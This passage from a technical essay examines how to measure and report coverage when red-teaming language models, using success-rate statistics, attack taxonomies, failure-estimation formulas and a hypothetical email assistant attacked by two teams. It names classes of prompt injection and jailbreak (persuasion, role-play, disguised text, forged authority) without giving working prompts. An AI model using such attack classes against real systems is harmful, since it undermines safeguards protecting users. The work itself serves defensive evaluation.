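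Real models show the same effect, and not only at the very random setting that Chouldechova and colleagues used. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, and none succeeded in their main benchmark. They then collected 100 replies to each request at the software's default level of randomness. A judge that scored how specific and convincing the replies were found at least one success for half of the requests. The model apparently did not resist all 50 requests after all, though the figure of half may be too high, because some of the replies were incoherent and picking the best of 100 gives a judge more chances to make a mistake.

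The arithmetic assumes the attempts are all different. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a batch of results in which every stored reply came from the model, but together they amounted to one attempt, repeated. Nobody could have noticed this by reading the replies, so the paper recommends counting the distinct ones. If Team A's 40 attempts were really four attacks, each sent ten times to a model with its randomness switched off, the team would miss a 5% weakness 81% of the time, not 13%.

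Attacks can also differ in wording and still all fail. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 variants of a jailbreak method that encodes requests, trying each variant on the same 100 requests to Mistral 7B, a small open model. The best variant succeeded with 81 requests, while 15 variants failed with all 100. A team that tested only one variant, chosen at random, would therefore have had a 42% chance of seeing no successes and missing the model's vulnerability to the method.

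Even the successful variants tended to fail on the same requests. The six in the most successful group each succeeded on 49% to 81% of requests. If their failures had been independent, together they would have succeeded on 99.9%, but they succeeded on 95%. The formula therefore tends to make a series of similar attempts look more thorough than it was.

MITRE similarly warns ATT&CK's users not to shout "Bingo" after dealing with one way of carrying out a technique. The practical remedy is to set a minimum number of attempts for each class, require several variants, and claim less. A red team can support the claim "no success in 60 varied attempts at role-play", but not "safe against role-play". Sixty attempts in each of the assistant's 24 cells would total 1,440, six times what either team had. Software can manage that easily, but people writing attacks by hand would struggle.

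### One threat, three sets of labels

ATT&CK provides the best available evidence on whether organisations label attacks the same way. Virkud and colleagues studied Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three commercial products that watch a company's computers for signs of an attack. Each product has hundreds of rules, which raise an alert when they match suspicious activity. Analysts typically label each rule by hand with one or more ATT&CK techniques. The researchers collected 2,251 labelled rules in October 2022 and counted a technique as covered if a product had at least one rule for it.

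To compare the labels, they looked for specific threats, such as a named virus or criminal group, that the rules of at least two products mentioned, and found 37. For 19 of these, no two products shared a label. The labels matched completely for only one threat. Overall, the products agreed on 37 of the 296 labels they had given these threats, or 12.5%.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because two companies may write rules for different parts of a criminal group's behaviour. But the researchers also found different labels on rules that detect the same activity. For example, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for the misuse of a standard network tool, but Elastic labelled it as a way to control a machine remotely and Splunk labelled it as a way to steal data. Both labels fit MITRE's descriptions. Labels were sometimes inconsistent within a single product too.

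A MITRE staff member argued that inconsistent labels may not be a problem and could even be good. Virkud and colleagues agree that the inconsistency does little harm when an experienced analyst uses a label to understand an incident. It matters much more when a customer compares two products' coverage percentages, because the same technique label may refer to different activity in each.

A red-teaming list could get better agreement than this if it had fewer classes and written rules for close cases, as PIAtlas does, although the high agreement reported for PIAtlas is between a language model and one PIAtlas author. Two organisations could also label a sample of each other's attacks before comparing totals. If they agreed on only one label in eight, the comparison would not be worth making.

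### Equal counting

Suppose the email assistant's four attack classes count equally. Team A tested persuasion and role-play, so it has covered 50%. The list's maintainers could change that figure without any change in the testing. If they split persuasion into flattery, urgency and pleading, and Team A's attempts happen to include all three, its coverage rises to four classes of six, or 67%. If they instead split disguised text into three, its coverage falls to two of six, or 33%.

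Counting all entries equally also gives full credit for easy or unimportant ones. The three products in the study by Virkud and colleagues covered between 48% and 55% of ATT&CK's techniques. When the researchers counted only rules that the companies rated as high-risk, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. (Carbon Black does not publish risk scores.) A large crowdsourced set of rules covered 79% of the techniques, and its coverage also fell when the researchers excluded the less critical rules.

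One answer is to weight the classes by how likely and how harmful the attacks are. If persuasion gets 50% of the weight, forged authority 30%, and role-play and disguised text 10% each, Team A's coverage is 60%. A team that tested only role-play and disguised text would score 20%. Weights also solve the splitting problem, because if persuasion were split into smaller classes, they would share its 50%.

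But somebody has to choose the weights, and attackers can respond to them. If a developer concentrates on the heavily weighted classes, an attacker has good reason to try the others. Weights are therefore more useful for dividing a budget than for producing a final score. A table of results by class takes more space than one percentage but doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what attackers will do.

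### How far the comparison with ATT&CK holds

A detection product covers a technique if it has a rule that might detect it, whereas a red team covers a class by trying an attack. This difference limits how far the ATT&CK percentages apply to red-teaming. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques, often because no rule could work well. Some of these techniques happen outside the company's systems, such as studying its staff on social media. Others resemble normal activity so closely that a rule would raise constant false alarms. A red team can still attempt an attack that is hard to detect, so gaps in its list are harder to justify.

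The researchers also read the rules without testing whether they worked, and they chose these products partly because the rules were available. Their study shows that the coverage percentage is a poor measure, but it doesn't show that the products are poor.

The problems with labels and counting do carry over to AI, because they come from using a list of techniques as a score, and the commercial pressure carries over too. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 security companies that used ATT&CK in their advertising. A firm that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". MITRE advises users not to aim for 100%, since not every technique is relevant to every organisation. AI developers would also be tempted to advertise a high figure if customers or regulators began to ask for one.

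### When the developer knows the list

Ren and colleagues concluded from their interviews in China that a taxonomy can weaken the test it is meant to organise. When defence teams saw the listed risks, they often strengthened the system against them before the red team arrived. Known categories of attack were then less effective, and red-teamers came under pressure to produce something new instead of testing old weaknesses thoroughly.

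The evidence for this is thin. The study's example of such pressure, the manager who told the risk specialist's team to avoid documented attacks, is one case among 17 interviews. The study also did not measure whether the strengthened systems were harder to break. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would affect any published list.

If a developer reads that forged authority is on the list and makes the assistant resist it in all its forms, the better test result reflects a real improvement. The test is spoiled only if the model has learned to recognise particular attacks and not the class they belong to. Damianakis and Psounis describe SecAlign, a defence that trains a model on two simple kinds of prompt injection. Its developers reported that the model also resisted stronger attacks that it had not seen in training, but attackers who adapted to the defence later broke its successor,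 Meta-SecAlign.

A red team can publish its classes of attack and still write new attacks for every test. It can also replay some old ones to see what the developer has fixed. If last year's forged emails now work 2% of the time and newly written ones work 15% of the time, the model has probably learned those specific emails. Keeping the whole list secret would also prevent this kind of preparation, but then outsiders couldn't check what the test had covered. Ren and colleagues suggest taxonomies as one remedy for unimaginative testing, because a red team can use them to compare and combine strategies and look for blind spots.

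New wording doesn't help with attack classes that the list omits. A developer that works only on the listed classes can improve its score every year while the assistant remains just as vulnerable to everything else, and only attacks from outside the list would reveal this.

### A fixed part and a free part

These replies point towards a two-part exercise, much like the one Ganguli and colleagues suggested after their crowd exercise. In the fixed part, the team works through an agreed version of the list, making a minimum number of newly written, varied attempts in every cell, and the same judge assesses them all. In the free part, people attack the system however they like and label their attacks afterwards.

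With a budget of 1,800 attempts, for example, the email assistant's red team could make 60 in each of the 24 cells and keep 360 for the free part. If every cell had a weakness that each attempt had a 5% chance of exposing, the fixed part would probably miss about one of the 24. None of the studies described here tests how best to divide a budget, so the 80:20 split is only an illustration.

The fixed part can show which classes a team tried, how hard it tried, and whether this year's assistant resists them better than last year's did. It also provides coverage and the attack success rate, the two figures that Damianakis and Psounis want evaluations to report. Two organisations can compare their results if they used the same version of the list, the same number of attempts, attackers of similar skill and consistent labels. Even good results don't show how an assistant would handle a class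 that isn't on the list, and they show little about how it would handle an attacker more skilful or patient than the red team.

The free part can prove that a failure exists, and sometimes that the list is missing an attack class. Its success rate means very little, since the testers chose their own targets and stopped when they liked. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic has similarly described red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. If testers discover a new attack class in the free part this year, the team can add it to the fixed part next year. Readers can still follow the trend if the team reports that year's results under both the old list and the new one.

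Free testing needs some organisation, because testers with little time tend to stay with the risks where they succeed quickly, as in the crowd exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed in 2024. Paying more for the first example of a new kind of attack than for the tenth of an old one would give them a reason to move on. Having them test before they see the fixed list would also help keep its examples from shaping their ideas. The free part should not have a pass mark. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people may share less about weaknesses if they think they are being audited.

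Kennedy and colleagues describe the main aim of red-teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Even both parts together can't guarantee such a view. If the free part finds nothing new, there may be little left to find, or the testers may all have thought of the same things.

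## Estimating the failures that nobody has found

A red team's records contain some evidence about what it missed. If nearly every successful attack exposes a failure that the team has already seen several times, more of the same testing will probably find few new failures. If many failures have turned up only once, others probably haven't turned up at all. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest when they have caught only some of them, and software testers have borrowed their formulas.

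### Failures as species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to look for crashes and other faults. Each input is like an animal caught in the forest, and the behaviour it triggers is like the animal's species. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already found carry almost all the available information about those not yet found. For a red team, each successful attack would be a catch and each kind of failure a species.

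Suppose a team's 200 successful attacks fall into 40 kinds of failure, of which 12 occurred once and eight occurred twice. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next success will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen once, f₁, by the number of successes, n:

f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%.

This works because each of the 200 successes can be compared with the other 199 as if it had been found last. Twelve are of a kind that the others don't include, so 6% of the successes would have been new. The next success should be new about as often.

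A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower bound on the number of kinds still unseen. It also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen twice:

f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 12² / (2 × 8) = 9.

The total is then at least 49 kinds, so the team has found at most 82% of them (40 of 49). The missing 18% would account for only about 6% of successes because each kind is rare.

Böhme also gives formulas for predicting what more testing would find. If exactly nine kinds remain, another 200 successes should reveal six or seven of them and lower the chance of a new kind to about 1.6%. Ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample, which here means 400 successes.

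These estimates can change a lot as testing continues. Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and counted each route through the code as a species. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 routes, and Chao's formula gave an estimated total of about 6,370. After 24 hours it had found roughly 5,100, and the estimate had dropped to about 5,200. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, so the 24-hour estimate was too low. That estimate made the search look 98% complete after a day, but it was about 94% complete based on the final estimate of 5,408 routes.

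Böhme could estimate the risk of a crash even though the fuzzer never crashed the library. A crash would have counted as a new species, so it could be no more likely than finding a new species of any kind. After a day, the probability of that was under one in a million per input. A red team with no successful attacks can't apply the formulas to successes alone, but it could copy Böhme by sorting the harmless replies into kinds too.

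### Comparing two teams' finds

A second method, capture-recapture, needs two samples. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains it with frogs. Someone catches 41 frogs in a pond, bands them and lets them go. A week later, they catch 62 frogs, six of which have bands. If the share of banded frogs is the same in the whole pond as in the second catch, the pond holds 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424 frogs. A correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 377.

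Geer suggested using the method to count undiscovered software vulnerabilities, by commissioning three or more independent penetration tests of the same target. Two red teams could do something similar. Suppose they find 30 and 24 kinds of failure, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the kinds there are, the total is

30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

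Between them, the teams know of 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 kinds of failure, which leaves 18 of the estimated 60 undiscovered. With the small-sample correction, the estimated total is about 59, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 42 to 75. The two lists are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about 33 undiscovered kinds.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find the failures the first team found than any others. This assumption fails when the teams have the same training. Suppose the target has 100 kinds of failure, but neither team has the ideas needed to find half of them. If one team finds 30 of the other 50 and the second independently finds 24, they will have about 14 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 50. This estimate leaves out the 50 that neither team could find, and the teams can't tell from their results that it does.

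*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how badly such estimates can fail. Theodoro estimated how many actions an AI agent took, including those missing from every log, in a test where the true number was known. When the estimate combined activity logs with a record of the system's final state, its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. When it used only two activity logs, which lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10. Theodoro found that the output gave no warning when an estimate failed.

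A red team that wants to use this method should therefore look for a second team that works differently. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested how well models find known software vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities that different models missed overlapped only partly, as in the code searches by Galea Curmi and Wilde.

Other violations make the estimate too high. If one team concentrates on the chat box and the other on incoming email, they may have only three kinds of failure in common, and the estimated total rises to 240. Inconsistent labels also raise the estimate. If the teams share 12 kinds but recognise only six as the same, it doubles to 120. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem for ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples, where errors in reading the samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If the developer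 repairs everything the first team found before the second team starts, the teams may have no kinds in common, and the formula then divides by zero.

### Attacks are not random catches

The Good–Turing and Chao estimates assume that successes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. People writing attacks rarely work that way, because they reuse their own ideas and one another's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) discounts jailbreaks that share building blocks. If n equally important jailbreaks have an average similarity of ρ, on a scale from 0 to 1, its formula treats them as equivalent to

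n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With an average similarity of only 0.1, 200 jailbreaks count as about ten.

An attacker that learns from its results also changes the distribution. Suppose the team in the first example gets its next 1,000 successes by repeating the attack that works best. It still has 12 kinds seen once, so the Good–Turing estimate falls from 6% to 12 / 1,200 = 1%. That may be accurate for a team that keeps repeating itself, but it doesn't apply to an attacker with different habits.

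Learning from earlier tests can also make an estimate too low, because it can lead the tester to parts of the system that haven't been tested. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's tests, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3% because the fuzzer had adapted. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme notes that the independence assumption holds for tools that ignore the results of earlier tests. A red team could therefore reserve part of its budget for attacks chosen without using earlier results, and calculate its estimates from those alone.

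The estimates also depend on what counts as one kind. Suppose a stricter labeller splits three of the eight kinds seen twice into two kinds each. The team now has 43 kinds, with 18 seen once and five seen twice. Without any new attacks, the Good–Turing estimate rises from 6% to 9%, and Chao's lower bound rises from nine unseen kinds to 18² / (2 × 5) ≈ 32.

A judge's false alarms can have a similar effect, because mistakes that don't recur look like rare discoveries. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) had language models scan the same code for vulnerabilities five times. The models made 161 distinct reports that matched nothing on the reference list, and 80 of these appeared in only one of the five runs. By Good–Turing reasoning, about a fifth to a quarter of such reports in a sixth run would be new, but the estimate can't show how many of the new reports would be real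 vulnerabilities.

Even with a perfect judge and random attacks, a team can draw conclusions only about failures that its methods can produce. Böhme gives the example of a phone app flaw that appears only when the battery is low. A tool that can't simulate a low battery will never find it. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) limits its own result in the same way. It estimates from ten identical scans of Pillow, another image library, that 302 findings are within reach of its method, but it does not present this as the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow.

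### The chance that a user meets an unknown defect

A developer deciding whether to release a product may care more about how many people will run into the remaining defects than about how many defects remain. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good–Turing fraction to reports from people trying out software before its release. If 1,000 reports include five defects that only one person reported, the estimated chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect is at most 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. The estimate tends to be too high because it counts every defect reported once as evidence of unseen ones, even an ordinary defect that happened to get a single report.

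However, the bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true average was 27.7%, but a developer with one set of reports would have had a 47% chance of getting an estimate that was too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on synthetic data. The estimate also applies only to the software in its current state, since repairing one defect can let users reach others behind it.

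The reports have to come from real use and count every encounter with a failure. Red-team results can't replace them, because how often a failure appears in those results reflects the testers' interests. Ordinary users' reports are also a poor guide to what attackers will find, because attackers look for rare failures on purpose. A weakness that one user in a million would encounter by accident can become common once somebody publishes instructions for exploiting it.

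### Whether the supply of failures runs out

Geer takes up the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Removing one vulnerability matters if there are six, but hardly at all if there are 6,000. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that they are dense: there are always more to find, just as there is always another fraction between any two fractions. Spring draws on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. Spring therefore recommends investing in fast repairs and in systems that can withstand attacks, while continuing to write software carefully.

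The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program has an endless supply of vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" in its Firefox browser, partly because people designed Firefox in modules that other people can understand. After an earlier model's scan led to 22 fixes, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release. The increase doesn't prove that the defects are finite, but it shows that an estimate based only on the first model's finds could have been very misleading.

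Mozilla's reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from modules that people wrote to be understood. The number of failures also depends on the rules in force. Spring defines a vulnerability as something that allows a breach of a security policy, and policies differ between organisations and change over time. If the number of possible failures is practically unlimited, the share found will always be close to zero. The Good–Turing estimate would still be useful, because it gives the chance that the next successful attack is new and doesn't require a finite total.

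### Forecasts for language models

The few researchers who have used these methods on language models have mostly done so for other purposes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses Good–Turing to analyse invented facts, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems models have learned, and *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) estimates how many different answers a model has yet to give to a repeated question. Theodoro cites a system that uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. None of this work estimates how many kinds of failure a red team missed in a language model.

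Researchers have done more work on how often a known kind of failure will occur. A clean test can't rule out a rare failure, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence it does provide. Suppose 520 prompts produce no harmful replies, and the developer wants to know whether the true rate is 1% or 0.5%. The clean result is only 7% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it is strong evidence for the lower. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the clean result is 77% as likely at the higher rate, so the developer has learned very little. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve its odds against a rate half as large.

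*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring the probability, p, that it produces a particular harmful output. Most prompts have a tiny p, but the highest p in a set tends to rise predictably as the set grows. In simplified form, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by a constant. If the worst of 100 prompts produces the output once in 10,000 tries and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000, then the worst of 10,000 would do so about once in 180.

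| Prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values. They tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that are now old. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts of the worst prompt's success rate were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

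They also used the forecasts to decide whether a red team should spend its budget on many prompts from a cheap attacking model or fewer from a better one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options' results differed more than a hundredfold, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while popular systems receive billions. The tester also has to name the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method can't estimate failures that nobody has thought of. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which compares ways of generating realistic examples of rare behaviours, has the same limit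 because it also starts from a specified behaviour. It found that none of the earlier training methods did better than sampling until some real examples appeared and then training a model on them.

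## Recording coverage so that another organisation can check it

If a red team reports only its success rate, outsiders can't check its coverage. They need to know which cells of the coverage map the team tested, how much effort it put into each, and how it decided that an attack had worked. Most of this is easy to record during a test but may be impossible to recover a year later, because the model has changed and the testers have moved on.

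### Making the map

The team first describes the system it will attack, including the model's version, the operator's instructions, the available tools and every place where outside text can enter. OWASP's *AI security testing*, an online guide, recommends testing with the same versions, permissions and filters that real users will have. It also recommends checking that the safeguards work in ordinary use before attacking them. Otherwise the team can't tell whether an attack defeated a safeguard or the safeguard never worked. If the email assistant also reads calendar invitations, they belong on the map even if the team has no time to test them.

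Next, the team chooses a taxonomy and records its version and the rules it will use for close cases. Writing only "the OWASP Top 10" is not enough, because the 2026 list differs from earlier ones.

Some cells may not apply to the system. The team should keep them on the map and write down why it did not test them. An annex to the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide works through an example of a chatbot that answers questions from a company's internal documents. The example sets aside one of its seven risk scenarios, in which someone reads documents without permission. It rates that attack as unlikely to work because the environment has no managed access rights. Anyone who reads this reason later will know to reopen the scenario if the company introduces access rights.

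Written reasons also let a reader disagree with an exclusion. Suppose Team B says that role-play doesn't apply to incoming email. Removing those three cells raises its attempted coverage from 20 of 24 (83%) to 20 of 21 (95%). A reader who thinks a stranger's email could easily contain role-play can put the cells back.

The team then decides how many attempts to make in each cell, based on how rare a weakness it wants to be able to find. It should do this before the test starts, so that nobody can stop early in a cell because the results look good. It should also record how many attempts it actually made, since an automated attacker may refuse some of the work, as AutoPI's did.

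The team records every attempt during the test. The entry below is an invented example for the cell where Team B had the most success.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Cell | Forged authority, incoming email, privacy leak |
| Target | Version 3.2 of the assistant, with its usual filters switched on |
| Attackers | Two employees who could see replies but not the model's internal workings |
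| Instructions | The full text that the attackers received |
| Attempts | 12 planned and 12 made: four different emails, three times each |
| Judge | A program that checks whether private data left the account |
| Result | 6 successes, all from two of the four emails |

Two of the emails worked every time and the other two never did, so reporting only "6 out of 12" would hide that difference. The full instructions matter because they can differ in as many as thirteen ways. For attacks that people write by hand, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends sending all traffic through a proxy, a program between the tester and the target that can save every message. The log then doesn't depend on testers remembering to write down their failures.

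### Labelling the attacks afterwards

Someone who doesn't know which cell the attacker was aiming for should label each attack, preferably without knowing whether it worked. The AutoPI tests showed that attackers don't always produce the attack they planned. Team B meant 12 of its emails to obtain private data by disguising their text. If all 12 turned out to be plain persuasion, the team's attempted coverage would fall from 20 cells to 19.

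Two people should label at least a sample, and the team should report how often they agreed. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) mentions blinding and reporting agreement as ways to avoid biased labels. When an attack combines several classes, the record should list the combination.

Some findings will not fit any cell. For example, if a tester gets the assistant to leak meeting notes through a calendar invitation, the 24-cell map has no row for it, and recording it in the email rows would hide the new attack surface. The team should list such findings beside the map, keep the year's total at 24 cells, and consider adding a row to the next version.

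### Translating the map into another taxonomy

Another organisation may use a different list of attack classes. Three of the email assistant's four classes have a fairly clear equivalent in PIAtlas, the six-class taxonomy of prompt injection. Persuasion corresponds to social engineering, role-play to scenario framing, and disguised text to obfuscation. Forged authority has no single equivalent, because PIAtlas separates authority claimed in prose (social engineering) from authority claimed through imitation formatting (structural spoofing).

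Team B tried all four classes on the original list, so its attempted coverage of classes was 100%. In PIAtlas it gets credit for social engineering, scenario framing and obfuscation, and also for instruction manipulation, which almost every injection includes. It gets credit for structural spoofing only if some of its emails imitated a trusted format. It planned no attacks that used output coercion, which restricts the form of the model's answer. Its coverage is therefore 4 of 6 (67%) or 5 of 6 (83%), and nobody can tell which without the attack texts.

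Moving to a coarser list causes the opposite problem. NIST's taxonomy would put all four kinds of email attack under indirect prompt injection. If the map had only one row for email and one for chat, it would show Team B as having covered all six cells. That would hide the missing role-play emails, and no later translation could recover the information. Whoever translates a map should record which classes they merged, which they had to guess at, and which have no equivalent.

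### What the two teams' map shows

Merging the records of Teams A and B gives the map below. "Found" means that at least one attack succeeded.

| Attack class and surface | Privacy leak | Fraudulent message | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, chat | Both found | Both found | A found, B did not |
| Role-play, chat | Both found | Both tried, neither found | B found, A did not |
| Disguised text, chat | Only B tried, not found | Only B tried, found | Only B tried, found |
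| Forged authority, chat | Only B tried, found | Only B tried, not found | Only B tried, not found |
| Persuasion, email | Only B tried, found | Only B tried, found | Only B tried, not found |
| Role-play, email | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Disguised text, email | Only B tried, not found | Only B tried, not found | Untested |
| Forged authority, email | Only B tried, found | Only B tried, found | Only B tried, found |

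Both teams tested the same six cells, Team B alone tested another 14, and neither tested the remaining four. Team A found failures in four cells and Team B in 12, with three in common. Together they found failures in 4 + 12 − 3 = 13 cells, so their findings overlap by 3/13, or 23%.

Most of this apparent disagreement arises because the teams tested different cells. In ten of the 13 cells, only one team found a failure, and Team A never tested eight of those ten. Both teams tested six cells. At least one team found a failure in five of those six, and both did in three, so their findings overlap by 60%.

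A reader can't learn any of this from the teams' overall success rates, 25% and 10%. Those rates also understate the difference in skill, because Team B did better in the cells that only it tested than in the six that both teams tested. In those six cells, Team A succeeded in 60 of 240 attempts (25%) and Team B in 5 of 72 (7%).

The teams disagreed in two of the shared cells, probably for different reasons. In one, they made 52 attempts in total to elicit dangerous advice through persuasion, and all 15 successes were Team A's. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, this would have happened less than 1% of the time, so the tests must have differed in some way. Team B's testers may have been less persuasive, or its judge may have been stricter. The records of attackers and judges could show whether either explanation is right.

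Role-play aimed at the same harm succeeded once in 52 attempts, and Team B made the successful attempt. Team B made 12 of the 52 attempts, so if both teams were equally likely to succeed on each attempt, a single success would be Team B's 12/52 ≈ 23% of the time. The developer would learn more by repeating that attack than by comparing the teams.

A third organisation could use the map to decide where to start. With 240 attempts, the same number as each of the first two teams had, it could make 60 in each of the four untested cells. It could not have known to choose those cells from the two teams' success rates alone.

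### What existing guidance asks for

Several of the guidance documents described here recommend parts of this map, but none recommends one this detailed. In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedures or requirements for reporting red-teaming. They compared six exercises and found that only three had published specific examples of harmful behaviour and only one had released its full set of attacks. The survey ends with questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise.

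| Guidance | A named taxonomy? | Untested areas? | Number of attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question bank from Feffer and colleagues | No, but it asks which vulnerability the team looked for and why | Only indirectly, through the team's possible blind spots | No, but it asks for the time, computing power and money used |
| Guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute | No, but it suggests the OWASP Top 10 as a reference | Yes, for high-risk scenarios that the team decided not to run | No, but someone could count them from the logs |
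| Testing guide from OWASP | It points to its own list of threats | Yes, every untested threat category | It asks for the size of the attack collection and how often each finding recurs |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | It names four risks but no attack classes | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |

OWASP's testing guide comes closest to a coverage map. It tells teams to set minimum coverage before they start and states that "coverage gaps are findings". For agents, its requirements include which layers the team tested, such as the model's reasoning or its use of tools, and how deeply. But a team could meet these requirements by giving one total for each layer, which would not show any empty cells within that layer.

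The Japan AI Safety Institute's annex includes a table that matches each risk scenario to the aspects of safety it affects, such as privacy or robustness. If the scenarios don't cover an aspect well enough, the team has to write new ones. The table checks coverage of harms well, but a team could fill all of it using only one kind of attack.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides an exercise into eight phases and emphasises reproducible findings. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the July draft, in which testers chart every point where an attacker could reach the system and then apply known taxonomies to the chart to plan their attacks. This is much the same idea as a coverage map. The draft's suggested measures include attack success rate and pass@k, which counts a goal as achieved if any of k attempts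 works. NeuralTrust's summary doesn't mention reporting untested areas.

Other recent standards mainly cover different kinds of test. STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of what a model knows about chemical and biological threats. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with it. These reports need a map less because readers can look up what a benchmark's fixed questions cover.

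*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes a short summary format for evaluations in general. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its methods, data and measures. According to UK AISI, an international network of government institutes also recommends describing each evaluation separately, including the effort made to draw out the model's abilities. A red team could attach a coverage map to a report in any of these formats.

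### The European code

The EU code carries more legal weight than the other documents. CSET explains that regulators will presume that a developer who follows the code complies with the AI Act. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

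The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter would not normally apply to a company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model.

Developers who sign the code promise to give the AI Office all test results relevant to the most serious risks and to explain how they ran and scored each test. They must also test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks, and these tests must be broader and deeper the more the case for release depends on the safeguards. The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Because these are all categories of harm, a developer could report on each of them after trying only one class of attack.

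The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five attempts drawn from Team B's 240 would cover at most five of its 20 cells. If a tenth of the attempts were mislabelled, five samples would include at least one of them about 41% of the time, and 30 samples about 97% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and a coverage map would help it decide which cells to ask about.

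### What developers publish

Developers usually describe their tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Some cards include the number of attempts. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic gave some results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as pass@5, meaning success in at least one of five attempts. Those tests measured the model's capabilities, though, not how many kinds of attack it could resist.

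Coverage figures are harder to find. Neither Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon nor OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red gives any.

Such omissions matter because readers use these documents to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how test results become claims about a model's remaining risk in documents such as the Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card.

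By one measure, developers have also become less open in general. Their average score on an index cited in *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The largest gaps were in training data, computing power and the effects of models after release, so the drop is only weak evidence about red-teaming.

### Reasons for withholding a map

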